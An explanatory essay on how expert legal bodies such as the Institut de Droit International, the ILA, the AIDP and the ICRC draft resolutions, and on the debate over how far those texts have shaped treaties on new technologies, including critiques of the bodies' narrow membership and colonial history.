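# How Expert Legal Bodies' Resolutions Have Shaped Treaties on Emerging Technologies

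## The expert bodies, their resolutions and the ways law is made

Expert legal bodies are organisations whose members or staff draft legal texts as experts and have no power to bind states. Two of the oldest date from 1873, when telegraph cables already crossed the Atlantic and no general treaty protected them. Such bodies have since drafted rules for radio, aircraft, new weapons, computer networks and AI. Much of this work takes the form of resolutions, which are texts that a body formally adopts. Some resolutions closely resemble treaties that governments concluded later, and lawyers disagree about how much credit the experts deserve for that. Because a resolution never becomes law on its own, judging the experts' influence requires knowing who writes these texts, how a draft becomes a resolution, and how states make law.

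### The Institute, the ILA and the criminal lawyers

The Institut de Droit International, or Institute of International Law, began with a meeting of eleven jurists in the town hall of Ghent, Belgium, on 8 September 1873. The French-language history *L'Institut de Droit international (IDI)* credits the meeting above all to Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns, a Belgian lawyer, and Gustave Moynier of Geneva, who had helped to found the Red Cross committee ten years earlier. Both sides in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 had failed to honour the first Geneva Convention, and in 1872 arbitrators settled the *Alabama* dispute between the United States and Britain. According to Dunoff (2023), in *Symposium on 150 Years of the Institut de Droit International*, these two events prompted leading lawyers to create both the Institute and the International Law Association (ILA) in 1873.

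The Institute of International Law (2025) describes itself in its statutes as an "exclusively learned society, without any official nature" and caps its membership at 132 people under 80, with no limit on older members. Existing members elect new ones by secret ballot, mostly from candidates put forward by national groups, and no election may give the nationals of one state more than a fifth of the places. Members elected 693 people between 1873 and 2001, according to the Institute of International Law's *Commission d’histoire de l’Institut* (2017). Newcomers join as Associates, who vote on resolutions alongside full members, and become full members after taking an active part in three sessions, which are held at most two years apart.

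A resolution starts with a rapporteur, the member who studies the question and drafts the text, and a working group of at least six. The Institute of International Law's revised rules (2025) set out the steps that follow. The rapporteur sends the group a preliminary report and a questionnaire, uses the replies to write a provisional report with a draft resolution, collects comments, and then writes a final version that a majority of the group supports. Dissenters may submit counter-proposals. Every member receives the final report three months before the session, where the full Institute debates it in French and English, normally in private. Under the 2023 version of the rules, members voted on each article and then on the whole text by roll-call, and adoption required a majority of those voting and at least 25 votes in favour. If two states are in dispute over the subject, their nationals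 may speak but must abstain.

The working group's draft may contain findings about existing law, proposals for developing it, or mere wishes. Lawyers use "codification" for writing down existing law systematically and "progressive development" for proposing new law. One resolution can do both, sometimes within a single article, and a reader who mistakes a proposal for a finding will overstate what the experts established.

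The ILA grew largely out of the peace movement and has had an open membership from the start. It has several thousand members in national and regional branches and works through about twenty committees, including one on AI and technology law created in May 2025. The ILA chooses committee members from its branches' nominees, who must have expertise as academics or practitioners. Each committee has a four-year mandate, which the Executive Council can renew. Committees report to the ILA's conference, held every two years, where the plenary votes on their recommendations.

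Criminal lawyers have their own body, the International Association of Penal Law, usually known by its French initials, AIDP. It was founded in 1924 and succeeded an older union of criminal lawyers that did not survive the First World War. Individuals join it, mostly through national groups, and it holds a world congress roughly every five years. The work for each congress is divided into four sections. In each section, a general rapporteur sends questions to rapporteurs in many countries, a preparatory meeting drafts a resolution from their answers, and the congress votes on it. All four sections of the AIDP's *XXIst International Congress of Penal Law 2024*, held in Paris, dealt with AI, covering the general principles of criminal liability, particular offences, the administration of justice, and international law.

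### Why the Red Cross committee is different

Five citizens of Geneva, including Moynier, founded the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 1863. It is still a private association under Swiss law, and its governing Assembly consists of 15 to 25 Swiss citizens who choose their own successors, but states have given it public tasks. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, to which practically every state is a party, entitle its delegates to visit prisoners of war. The Statutes of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which governments helped to adopt in 1986, also charge it with preparing developments in humanitarian law, the law that limits how wars are fought and protects people affected by them. ICRC lawyers who circulate a draft rule on a new weapon are therefore doing a job that governments assigned to them, whereas the Institute, the ILA and the AIDP have no such assignment. ICRC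 texts also differ in origin, because staff write them, often after meetings with outside military, medical and legal specialists, and no wider membership votes on them.

The ICRC is one of the voting members of the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which normally meets every four years. The ICRC, the federation of national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, each national society and each state party to the Geneva Conventions have one vote each. Because governments vote on the Conference's resolutions, these are not expert resolutions or the ICRC's own work. They are not treaties either, but they are evidence of what states were ready to support.

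### The International Law Commission

The United Nations has its own expert body, the International Law Commission, which comes up often in the history of treaties. The General Assembly set it up in 1947 to carry out the Assembly's task under the UN Charter of encouraging the progressive development and codification of international law. Its 34 members sit as individuals, but the Assembly elects them for renewable five-year terms. The Commission must also report to the Assembly, where governments comment on its drafts. A private body has no such channel and must find a government willing to listen, but its independence can be useful. Dunoff, summarising an essay by the South African jurist Dire Tladi, notes that the Institute condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine and that the Commission would be very unlikely to adopt such a statement.

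The same people often sit in both the Institute of International Law and the International Law Commission. Of the twelve Associates the Institute elected at its latest session, in Rabat in August 2025, four were members of the Commission. One of the four later resigned from the Commission, and in May 2026 its remaining members filled her seat with Olufemi Elias, a vice-president of the Institute, as the Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026) shows. This overlap matters a good deal when tracing where a treaty's ideas came from.

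### How states make law, and where experts come in

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that consent to it. Governments first agree to negotiate, often through the UN General Assembly or at a meeting of the parties to an existing treaty. Delegates then work through a draft, bracket the disputed passages, settle on a final text and open it for signature. Signature alone does not usually bind a state. The state must also ratify the treaty under its own constitutional procedure, and the treaty must enter into force, typically once a fixed number of states have ratified it. In some forums delegates decide by consensus, which lets a single state hold up the text. Expert drafters have the best chance of shaping a treaty early on, when negotiators need a first draft to work from.

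Customary international law is unwritten. It forms when states generally behave in a certain way and accept that the law requires or permits them to, a conviction that lawyers call *opinio juris*. The International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on identifying custom require both elements, and the practice must be widespread, representative and consistent. Under those conclusions, the conduct of private bodies does not count as practice, but it can matter indirectly when states react to it. A treaty rule can also become custom and so bind states that never joined the treaty.

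Under Article 38(1) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, the judges apply treaties, custom and general principles of law. Subparagraph (d) adds judicial decisions and "the teachings of the most highly qualified publicists of the various nations" (writers on public international law) as subsidiary means for determining the rules. A judge may therefore consult an Institute resolution to find out whether a rule exists, but may not apply the resolution as if it were the rule. The 2018 conclusions took the same approach. In its commentary, the Commission advised readers to weigh the work of bodies such as the Institute and the ILA by considering, among other things, whether a text is meant to state existing law, how carefully the body worked, and how states received the result.

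The Commission has since returned to the subject. The International Law Commission's *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2025) contains thirteen draft conclusions, which cover court decisions, teachings and, under a separate heading, expert bodies. Under the draft, the works of experts "serving in their personal capacity" may serve as subsidiary means, which "are not a source of international law". The Commission adopted the draft on first reading on 27 April 2026 and the commentaries in July. States discussed that year's work in late October, in the debate on the UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026). The wording can still change at the second reading.

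In 2018 the Commission dealt with expert bodies under teachings, but it later gave them a separate heading. Oyarzábal (2025), in *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee*, explained that his committee chose the phrase "may serve" to set these bodies' works apart from the teachings that Article 38 expressly mentions. He said the committee had in mind the Institute, the ILA, the ICRC (with its "hybrid nature") and the Commission itself. The AIDP was not on his list but fits the description. The committee declined to treat public and private bodies separately because it thought that the line would be hard to draw in practice and that the quality of the work mattered more.

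The criteria for weighing an expert text include its reasoning, its method, the degree of agreement among the drafters, how the body selects its experts, and how representative they are. Representativeness is a concern, and *The ILC study on teachings as subsidiary means* (Borda, Mandelbaum and Pelliconi, 2026) describes a systemic lack of diversity in the use of teachings. Some members of Oyarzábal's committee wanted to add the extent to which a text seeks to state existing law. The committee accepted the point but moved it to the commentary, since some expert bodies do not try to state existing law. Reception by states is also a criterion, which makes the test partly circular, because a text's weight as evidence of the law then depends in part on whether governments accept it afterwards.

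### From a question to a rule

A resolution that ends up in a treaty usually travels like this:

1. A new machine or technique raises a question that existing law does not clearly answer, and a member, an officer or a member of staff proposes it for study.
2. A rapporteur, a committee or a legal department writes a text.
3. The body adopts the text and publishes it, so that anyone can cite it.
4. A sponsor state, meaning a government that takes the text into a negotiation and argues for it, picks it up. The secretariat of an international organisation sometimes does part of this work.
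5. Governments negotiate, and keep, alter or drop what the experts wrote.
6. States ratify the result.

The experts' proposals can also become law through custom, without the last three steps, if states begin to act as the experts proposed and say that the law requires it. Either way, governments have to act, and many texts get no further than publication.

Expert bodies can influence this process in three ways. They can put a subject on the agenda by persuading governments that a technology needs a legal rule. They can supply wording, from a single definition to a whole draft convention. And they can guide interpretation, when judges, government lawyers or military legal advisers use an expert text to decide what an existing rule requires in a new situation. Expert manuals, which are sets of numbered rules with commentary in which invited specialists say how existing law applies, influence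 law almost entirely through interpretation. A text can have one kind of influence without the others. For example, a resolution may start a negotiation but contribute nothing to the final text. The criteria in the Commission's draft matter mostly for interpretation and for custom, because a delegation can copy wording from any text, whatever its legal weight.

### Telling influence from coincidence

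A likeness between an expert draft and a later treaty does not by itself show that the draft shaped the treaty. Researchers can infer influence more safely if they also check which text came first, what wording matches, what the negotiators said, and what would probably have happened without the draft.

The ILA says that the UNESCO Convention on the Protection of the Underwater Cultural Heritage, a 2001 treaty about shipwrecks and other sunken remains, was based on a draft by one of its committees. The dates are consistent with this, since the ILA approved its draft at Buenos Aires in 1994, seven years before the treaty. They show that the treaty did not inspire the draft, but not that the draft influenced the treaty.

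The wording is more informative, provided that the matching words are distinctive and the two texts did not both take them from an earlier source. The two texts share a title and a purpose. However, the technical rules in the treaty's annex follow a charter that ICOMOS, an organisation of heritage specialists, adopted in 1996. So a second expert body can also claim to have shaped the treaty, though a different part of it.

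Negotiators' own statements, in conference records, official explanations to parliaments or later recollections, are often the best evidence of a resolution's influence, but they still need care. Expert bodies like to claim success. A diplomat may cite a learned society to dignify a position the government already held, while another may copy a clause without mentioning its source. If the jurist who drafted a resolution later took part in the negotiations, it may be impossible to tell whether the idea reached them through the resolution or through the jurist.

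European governments negotiated a draft convention on the underwater heritage within the Council of Europe in the mid-1980s but never adopted it. The subject was on the agenda before the ILA's committee existed, so it is hard to credit the ILA with putting it there, but it is fairly plausible that the ILA's draft affected the timing and wording of what followed. Any account of what would have happened without an expert text is an estimate, though a firmer one where governments also had a rival draft or regulated a similar technology without an expert text.

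## The view that expert bodies write the first draft of the law

Admirers of the expert bodies argue that by the time diplomats negotiate law on a new subject, specialists have usually framed the questions and often drafted the clauses, and governments mostly edit that work. They do not claim that resolutions bind governments. The founders of the Institute of International Law believed something similar about their own role, and later writers have proposed a mechanism for this influence and offered some evidence.

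### The legal conscience of 1873

The founders aimed to formulate principles that would correspond to the "legal conscience of the civilized world". They thought that law already existed in the shared convictions of the peoples they considered civilised, which excluded most of humanity, and that trained jurists could put it into words without waiting for a diplomatic conference.

Dunoff, summarising an essay by Sara Dezalay, offers a more practical reason to expect governments to listen. Many of the early codifiers were distinguished academics who were independent enough of governments to claim that they spoke for law and not for politics, but well enough connected to Europe's political elites for their drafts to matter.

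In 1973, the Institute's centenary year, the British judge Gerald Fitzmaurice assessed its contribution in lectures at the Hague Academy of International Law. He wrote of its founding that international law "needed to be institutionalized". Individual reformers could publish, but a standing body could work through years of drafts and objections to produce a single text. Fitzmaurice was himself a member, and other insiders have since made similar assessments. Réseau Multipol's contents list for the Institute's 150th-anniversary book has 45 chapters. The last, by former secretary-general Marcelo Kohen, is titled (in translation) "150 years of influence in international law".

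### Why governments would ask for help

Political scientists have since offered an explanation that does not rely on a legal conscience. In *Introduction*, which opens a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Peter Haas (1992) described epistemic communities, networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project to which they apply them.

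Haas argues that governments often don't know what they want on technical subjects, though most theories of international relations assume they do. When scientists warned of damage to the ozone layer, ministers had to respond to a hypothesised threat to something invisible, seven to fifteen miles up. To work out their own interests, they needed someone to explain how the process worked and what each response would lead to, which they could not have learned by guessing at other governments' intentions. Specialists who provide that explanation also shape the list of options, and if they then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the crisis that brought them in. Haas adds that officials often notice the limits of their understanding only after a shock.

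A foreign ministry looking at a new weapon is in a similar position. Existing law may not clearly cover it, and officials may not know whether their own forces would gain or lose from a ban.

It is less clear whether lawyers fit the theory. Haas did not restrict it to natural scientists, but he did require shared beliefs about cause and effect, and international lawyers share a method and a vocabulary more than a theory of how the world works. The cases in his special issue included whaling, ozone, food aid and banking regulation, where most of the relevant experts were not lawyers. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) complained that most research still looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. Haas therefore offers a plausible mechanism for the influence of legal bodies but little direct evidence of it. He also accepted that power limits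 what experts can achieve. One study in the issue, on British and American economic planning after the Second World War, concluded that experts could agree only in areas away from the main political fights.

### What a ready text does

Sandesh Sivakumaran's *The Influence of Teachings of Publicists on the Development of International Law* gives the fullest legal version of the argument. He divides the "publicists" of the International Court's Statute into bodies with a mandate from states, expert groups without one, and individual scholars, and argues that all three sometimes originate rules. Part of the reason is that government lawyers work under time pressure and use expert writing as a "shortcut" instead of doing the research themselves.

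His best example concerns naval war. In 1986 William Fenrick published an article on exclusion zones, the areas of sea that a warring state declares dangerous to enter. A group of naval, military, government, Red Cross and academic lawyers, including Fenrick, then drafted the San Remo Manual on armed conflict at sea. They used his article as their starting point on exclusion zones, and their commentary reproduces passages of it almost word for word. Canada's military manual of 2001 describes its section on hostilities at sea as "derived from" the San Remo text. The British manual of 2004 repeats that text "when appropriate and possible". Both governments copied the text even though they have capable legal departments. This is unusually strong evidence, because the wording matches and both governments acknowledge the source. But a military manual is a state's guidance to its own forces, and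 neither government had to get other states to agree to it.

Sivakumaran's example of a treaty is the UN's 1997 convention on international watercourses, which he traces to the combined work of the ILA, the Institute and the International Law Commission. The ILA had adopted its Helsinki Rules on sharing international rivers in 1966, and states drew on them in the Mekong basin in 1975 and in southern Africa in the 1990s. In the convention's preamble, states acknowledged the "valuable contribution" of governmental and non-governmental organisations, without naming any. However, the private rules reached the negotiators with help from the Commission, which had worked on the subject for years and wrote the draft that governments negotiated from.

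Besides saving research time, a respectable draft lets delegations start with the points in dispute instead of first having to agree on a structure, a scope and a set of definitions. A delegation that dislikes a clause then has to propose a better one. Sivakumaran makes the related point that once many recognised specialists have set out a common view of the law, disagreeing becomes harder, "though by no means impossible". He also thinks that governments accept a text more readily if their own lawyers had a chance to comment on the drafts. That is probably true, but such comments make it harder to tell who influenced whom.

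Courts and arbitrators rely on experts most where there is little settled law. In the *Salini* case, between two Italian construction companies and Morocco, the arbitrators had to decide what counts as an "investment". They used a checklist almost identical to one in a commentary by the scholar Christoph Schreuer, but did not cite him for it. Later tribunals cite the "*Salini* test", so counting citations understates Schreuer's influence. Counting citations can also overstate a scholar's influence, since a judge may decide a case and then ask a clerk to find a source to cite.

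Texts from bodies with an official mandate have a further advantage. Sivakumaran (2017) argues in *Beyond states and non-state actors* that states rarely respond to these texts and other lawyers treat the silence as acceptance. The standard example is the Commission's articles on state responsibility, which set out when a state is responsible for breaking international law. Bordin (2014) points out that the articles have considerable authority, although the General Assembly only took note of them and states never turned them into a treaty. By 2007 the UN Secretary-General had counted 129 cases that cited them. Silence adds less authority to texts from the Institute and the ILA, because nobody expects foreign ministries to respond to learned societies.

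Sivakumaran acknowledges two weaknesses in his account. First, he distinguishes influence from causation and asks only whether an idea passed from one person to another and affected them, which is easier to show than that a rule reads as it does because of the experts. Second, he sees no obvious reason why some groups' texts take hold while those of equally distinguished groups don't, or why the same group succeeds once and fails the next time. If the quality of the experts doesn't explain the difference, the politics of the subject is an obvious possible explanation.

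### What independence from governments buys

Private expert bodies have an advantage over official ones on subjects that diplomats avoid. Tladi, a former chair of the International Law Commission and a member of the private Institute of International Law, compares the two bodies in *The International Law Commission, the Institut, and States* (2023). Commission members who want re-election have reason to keep governments happy, and 16 of the 34 elected in 2021 worked mainly for governments. Institute members keep their seats for life, so they can take positions that governments dislike without risking their membership.

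Tladi sees the difference between the Institute and the Commission in the topics they choose. The Institute has studied self-defence, humanitarian intervention and the powers of the Security Council, and he thinks it "simply unthinkable" that the Commission would take these on at present. Even self-determination proved too controversial for the Commission's long-term programme. When the Commission did take up the protection of the atmosphere, it left out the precautionary and polluter-pays principles.

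He also finds it in the wording. In 2009 the Institute resolved, without qualification, that immunity for officials' acts does not apply to international crimes. The Commission's 2022 draft on the same subject leaves some international crimes out of this exception and adds a section of safeguards. The Institute's 1997 resolution on the environment includes a right of every human being "to live in a healthy environment", which no Commission text contains.

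This last example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a group of Latin American states had already written a right to a healthy environment into a regional treaty, the Protocol of San Salvador, in 1988. The Institute was ahead of the Commission but behind those governments. A bold text also may not be influential, since states may ignore a clause for the same reason the Commission would never have written it. Tladi himself is cautious, noting that many Commission members defy their own governments and that some Institute members may hold back because they hope for a seat on the Commission or the International Court.

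Governments have also noticed the value of independence. *State-Academic Lawmaking* (Hughes and Shereshevsky, 2023) describes states that cannot get a new rule through formal channels and instead promote their position through purportedly independent articles by eminent lawyers in leading journals. This supports the view that expert writing matters, since states would otherwise have little reason to use it. But in these cases the first draft of the law may be the government's, published under the expert's name.

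### Epidemics, 2020–21

The Institute's response to Covid-19 is the best recent example of a private body acting while an official one did not. According to the report by its rapporteur, Shinya Murase, Kohen asked members on 20 March 2020 how the Institute could help. Murase replied the next day with a seven-page concept paper, and within a week the Institute's officers had set up a working group. Murase circulated three reports between April and June and submitted the finished version on 30 December. On 4 September 2021, the Institut de Droit International (2021) adopted a text on the protection of "persons, communities and States from epidemics".

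The Commission, by contrast, refused a member's 2020 request to take up epidemics before its next session, according to Tladi. Two members tried again in 2021, but the Commission had still not added epidemics to its long-term programme when he wrote in 2023.

Murase (2021), in *Epidemics and International Law*, argued that lawyers had neglected epidemics and left them to the World Health Organization as a technical matter, although epidemics had killed far more people than the world wars. He called the Institute "well-positioned" to draft articles from the standpoint of general international law. States would decide whether to conclude a convention, but he hoped that the articles would have some "normative value" even if they never did. He thought the group had to work quickly, before interest faded, and compared it to the drafters of the UN Charter, who feared losing momentum once the war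 ended. He had seen momentum lost after the H1N1 influenza outbreak of 2009, when a colleague suggested that the Hague Academy study epidemics. Murase recalls with regret, in *Interrelationship Among Relevant Rules of International Law on Epidemics*, that the idea found little support and was soon forgotten.

Murase was right about the Commission, but leaders of more than twenty countries publicly called for a pandemic treaty in March 2021, five months before the Institute voted. The World Health Assembly adopted one in May 2025. The Institute's resolution therefore cannot have put the treaty on the agenda. It could still have supplied ideas or wording, since Murase's group had started work a year before those leaders spoke. Showing that would require matching clauses or confirmation from a negotiator.

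### What should follow if the view is right

If experts write the first draft of the law, their texts should appear before governments make their first proposals. Appearing before the treaty is weaker evidence, because treaties take years and almost any expert text can be finished sooner. The outer space rules of the 1960s and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers both seem to fit this view. The dates seem to fit it less well for pandemics.

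If this view is right, the experts' wording should also survive the negotiation, especially in the definitions, thresholds and exceptions that governments disagreed on. If negotiators kept the preamble and rewrote every contested article, the experts gave them a starting text but did not settle the disputed terms.

Finally, if the view is right, fields without an expert text should get their treaties later or not at all. This prediction is the hardest to check, because expert bodies choose their subjects and may favour those on which states are already close to agreement. At least one treaty fits it poorly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water in less than two weeks of talks in Moscow, working from governments' own drafts. A follower of Haas could reply that specialists had been shaping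 official thinking on arms control for years, and his special issue includes a study of the subject. But the credit would then go mainly to scientists and strategists, not to learned societies of lawyers.

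## The view that states decide, and that the experts speak for too few

Governments wrote the 1963 test-ban treaty from their own drafts, and some sceptics think most treaties come about that way even when experts have published a text beforehand. On this view, states know what they want and borrow expert wording when it suits them. Other critics are more troubled by who the experts are, since for most of the past 150 years they came from a small part of the world. The two criticisms are in tension, because if governments ignored the experts, the experts' narrow outlook would have done little harm.

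### Wilson's complaint

Woodrow Wilson made the first complaint to members of the Institute of International Law in May 1919, while governments in Paris were still settling the peace. He told them that international law had perhaps sometimes been "a little too much thought out in the closet", meaning the scholar's study. He said that lawyers had handled it too exclusively, and that they liked charted seas when the world had to venture onto uncharted ones. Dunoff, who quotes the speech, suspects that Wilson wanted to keep lawmaking for states alone. Wilson had also chaired the commission that wrote the Covenant of the League of Nations, so he had his own work to defend.

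The reasoning behind the remark starts from consent, since an expert draft can become a treaty only if enough governments want roughly what it contains. Governments usually have several drafts to choose from, including their own, and they pick the one that fits their plans. The experts then point to the likeness and claim credit. This would explain why one group's text takes hold while that of an equally distinguished group does not, a question Sivakumaran left open. It also fits his San Remo example, since Britain and Canada could leave out whatever they disliked.

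Dunoff's 2023 verdict was milder than Wilson's but still discouraging. Introducing six essays on the Institute and the ILA, he concluded that the two bodies' influence on codification had been "episodic, relatively limited, and not always salutary", despite their members' prominence and some very significant achievements. He offered two possible explanations without choosing between them. The bodies' leaders may have made mistakes, or the founders may have confused the authority that comes from knowing a subject with the authority to make binding decisions, which states and international organisations hold. If the founders were confused about this, better drafting would not help much.

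This view is based on a handful of short essays, mostly about the Institute, and nobody has systematically measured how much influence either body had. Dunoff does not side with Wilson. He thinks an exclusive role for states can no longer be defended, because lawmaking has opened to more participants since 1873.

The sceptical argument has a weakness too, because it can explain any outcome. Whether or not governments adopt a text, a sceptic can say they acted in their own interest. The argument is informative only if sceptics identify a government's interest before the experts write, and Haas argued that on a new technical subject the government may not yet know its interest. The argument is therefore most convincing where governments plainly do know their interests, as the United States does on the conduct of war.

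### Washington and the ICRC's study of custom

In December 1995 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, where governments vote, asked the ICRC to report on the customary rules of humanitarian law. ICRC lawyers worked on the report for nearly ten years and consulted more than 150 governmental and academic experts. They drew on the organisation's archives from nearly forty recent conflicts and commissioned research in nearly fifty countries. The study came out in 2005, with 161 rules in one volume and the supporting practice in another. MacLaren and Schwendimann's *An Exercise in the Development of International Law* describes the aim as a "photograph" of existing law.

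The United States has never ratified the two Additional Protocols of 1977, which extended the protections of the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC's lawyers found that many of the rules in the Protocols had become customary law. If they were right, the United States had to obey those rules anyway.

The US government was the first to respond formally, in a November 2006 letter from John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser, and William Haynes, the Pentagon's general counsel. In the published version, *A US government response to the International Committee of the Red Cross*, Bellinger and Haynes (2007) welcomed the effort and agreed that a significant number of the rules were already law in wars between states. But they would not accept the study's conclusions without further analysis, because they doubted its method.

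Bellinger and Haynes objected to both the quantity and the kind of state practice the study cited. For many rules, they wrote, the evidence fell short of the International Court of Justice's standard that practice be "extensive and virtually uniform". They argued that the study relied too much on military manuals and too little on what armies did in the field. They also criticised its use of General Assembly resolutions, which governments may support for reasons unrelated to law. In their view, it gave too much weight to statements by the ICRC itself and by campaigning organisations, and too little to contrary conduct by states outside the relevant treaties. They also thought it paid too little regard to the "specially affected" states, whose practice the Court had singled out. In the law of war, they argued, those are the states with a distinctive history of fighting.

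The other main objection concerned opinio juris, a state's belief that the law requires its practice. According to the study, sufficiently dense practice generally contains that belief, so separate proof is not usually necessary. Bellinger and Haynes replied that states often follow a rule because a treaty obliges them to, or as a matter of policy. The United States, for instance, says it will apply its military manuals in civil wars as well as in wars between states, without accepting any legal duty to do so.

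They then tested four rules in detail. Rule 157 gives states the right to universal jurisdiction over war crimes, meaning that their courts may try war crimes that have no connection with the state holding the trial. The study cited nineteen court cases for this rule. Bellinger and Haynes set aside four as irrelevant and six more because the courts had relied on treaties, which left nine cases from six countries. Rule 31 protects humanitarian relief workers but omits the treaties' requirement that the workers have the consent of the state where they operate.

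Henckaerts (2007), one of the study's two authors, replied in a personal capacity in the same issue of the ICRC's journal. In *Customary International Humanitarian Law*, he argued that custom requires no fixed number of instances, because some situations seldom arise. Practice on the white flag of truce is sparse but consistent, and in 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice settled a question about international canals from two precedents, Suez and Panama. Compliance with prohibitions is even harder to count, since states comply with a ban on a weapon by not using it. He thought prosecutions under universal jurisdiction were rare because a foreign court is an inconvenient place to try a distant crime, not because states doubt their right to hold the trial.

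He also defended using statements as evidence. Armies attack civilians in many wars, and only the statements of governments, courts and manuals show that other states regard these attacks as violations and not as a new practice. He said that resolutions and ICRC statements had never been decisive for any rule, and that statements by non-governmental organisations had been given no weight. He argued that all states, not only those considered specially affected, have a legitimate interest in the law because any country may find itself at war.

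His answer on opinio juris was weaker. He said the team had analysed it separately for every rule, but conceded that the published commentaries do not usually set out the analysis, which leaves readers unable to check the most disputed step.

In its 2018 conclusions on custom, the International Law Commission agreed with the United States that lawyers must establish practice and opinio juris separately, and it did not count ICRC statements as practice. But it counted verbal acts as practice, refused to rank battlefield conduct above them, and explained that "specially affected" does not refer to a state's power. The American reading of that term would have given the military powers the largest say over rules meant to restrain them. From outside government, Nicholls (2006) judged that the ICRC had captured a global consensus on what the law ought to be, but might have lost some respect by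 departing from the traditional definition of custom, which would mean that some of what it presented as existing law was a proposal.

The study itself contains some of the best evidence for the sceptics, because the experts wrote powerful states' objections into their account of the law where those states had objected clearly and early. Rule 45 forbids widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment, but France, Britain and the United States had persistently objected to applying it to nuclear weapons, and Henckaerts accepts that it has not become customary law for those weapons. The team also left out several provisions of the first Additional Protocol, including its ban on reprisals against civilians, because states outside the Protocol had not followed them.

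The letter also kept anyone from counting American silence as acceptance of the study. Sivakumaran says lawyers interpret silence this way when a text is officially mandated. Other governments and courts could still use the study.

### Whose legal conscience?

Georges Abi-Saab, an honorary member of the Institute and a former international judge, makes the second complaint in *The Institute of International Law and the Colonial Phenomenon*. Nine of the Institute's eleven founders were Europeans, and he takes their phrase "legal conscience of the civilized world" literally. One founder, the Scottish jurist James Lorimer, divided the rest of humanity into barbarians and savages. Under this scheme, peoples he classed as barbarian had partial rights under treaties, while those he classed as savage had none, so Europeans could treat their land as ownerless.

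Abi-Saab finds this idea in the Institute's texts. In 1885 the members thanked King Leopold II of Belgium for his humanitarian and civilising effort in founding the Congo Free State, a colony whose agents came to rely on forced labour. Their 1888 resolution on the occupation of territory set conditions for colonising powers, chiefly to prevent wars between them, and did not address whether they were entitled to the land. In 1929 the members adopted a declaration of the rights of man that promised rights to "everyone", but the rapporteur and other speakers made clear that this did not include colonial peoples.

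The Institute offered nothing of substance on decolonisation in the 1960s and 1970s, when dozens of countries became independent. The word first appeared in one of its resolutions in 1975, in a text on intervention in civil wars that excluded the subject from its scope. No resolution recognised decolonisation as a process with legal effects of its own until 2015.

This history supports both Wilson's side of the argument and the complaint about outlook. The Institute trailed governments on decolonisation, as they had adopted a declaration on colonial independence in the General Assembly in 1960. Similarly, in 1931 members discussed the League of Nations' mandates, under which the victors of the First World War administered former German and Ottoman territories. Some wanted to extend the system to all colonies, but the final resolution only restated what the League's Covenant already provided.

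Julia Emtseva's *Unveiling the "Legal Conscience of the Civilized World"* makes the bolder claim that the members' outlook entered the law itself. Her main evidence is the law of military occupation. The Institute's Oxford Manual of 1880 required occupiers to respect property and leave local laws largely in place. Drawing on work by Eyal Benvenisti and Doreen Lustig, she reads these rules as a pact between elites that protected owners and foreign investors from the invading army and from local workers who might exploit the disorder. The Manual, together with a declaration that governments had drawn up in Brussels in 1874, became a basis for the Hague Regulations of 1899, much of which survives in modern law. She extends the criticism to the Institute's 1969 resolution on military objectives, since only six of the 81 experts who adopted it came from outside the West.

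Emtseva acknowledges that the Manual also contained rules more favourable to people living under occupation, and that proving a connection between the members' background and the content of the law would take more research. One difficulty is that the Russian government called the Brussels conference and supplied its draft, so governments had a text on occupation before the Institute had a manual. Institute members were active behind the scenes at The Hague, but the ministers who sent the delegations came from the same countries and much the same class as the professors. When drafters and governments share an outlook, the finished treaty will reflect it whoever wrote the first version. The experts' texts could therefore have succeeded even if the experts, who came from a narrow group, had little influence on the treaties.

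### What a professor's standing is worth

Emtseva thinks the Institute's influence has since dwindled, and notes that courts now hardly refer to its work. She suggests its closed membership is part of the reason. Sara Dezalay, in *Legal Knowledge as Social and Political Capital*, traces a wider change in the legal profession. Well-connected professors led the early efforts at codification, but she argues that since the 1980s lawyers in multinational firms have taken over much of the work, and that a great deal of new law has come from contracts, investment treaties and arbitration. Many leading arbitrators still belong to the Institute or the ILA, but partly for the professional status.

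In her clearest example, the Institute and the ILA argued for some sixty years over what a state owed foreigners whose property rebels had damaged. The general principle that a state is not responsible for the acts of rebels did not appear in a UN text until 2001. By then, an exception for states that had failed to take due care was firmly established and mattered more than the rule.

If Dezalay is right, company lawyers may settle much of the law on a new industry before a learned society has finished its report. But her evidence comes from courts and arbitration, not treaty negotiations, where a government short of time may still welcome a professor's draft. She also cautions that codification has not simply moved from one place to another.

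### Who the members are now

In 2023 Emtseva counted 27 women in the 132 places at the Institute of International Law, about a fifth. The members elected their first African, the Egyptian judge Abdelhamid Badawi, in 1947, and their first woman, Suzanne Bastid, in 1948. They did not elect a second woman until 1975. The Institute has had members from fewer than eighty states, while the UN now has 193. The cap on numbers accounts for some of this, since 132 people could not cover every state even if each came from a different one. The nomination procedure also favours countries that are already well represented. A country with three members or associates has a national group that can propose candidates. Lawyers from elsewhere need the support of the governing Bureau or of members from other countries.

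The Institute of International Law's official reply, in its *Welcome message from the Secretary-General*, is that it has expanded to cover all regions of the world. Recent elections partly support this. In Angers in 2023, the Institute elected ten associates, four of them women (Institute of International Law, 2023). In Rabat two years later, seven of the twelve new associates were women. The Rabat group included jurists from Brazil, Kenya and Morocco, but most of the other nine were Europeans. At about eleven new associates every two years, replacing the whole membership would take nearly 25 years.

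Members have also changed the founding language. Under the *Statuts de l'Institut de Droit international* (2017), the Institute of International Law still answered to the civilised world and chose its associates from among the *hommes* (men) of various nations. Members amended both articles in 2023, and the statutes now refer to the "needs and aspirations of the international community", with *personnes* replacing *hommes* in the French text. The Institute also gave Abi-Saab and a colleague a chapter on colonialism in its anniversary book (Institute of International Law, 2023), and in Rabat it retitled a commission on social justice to include "the lasting impact of colonization".

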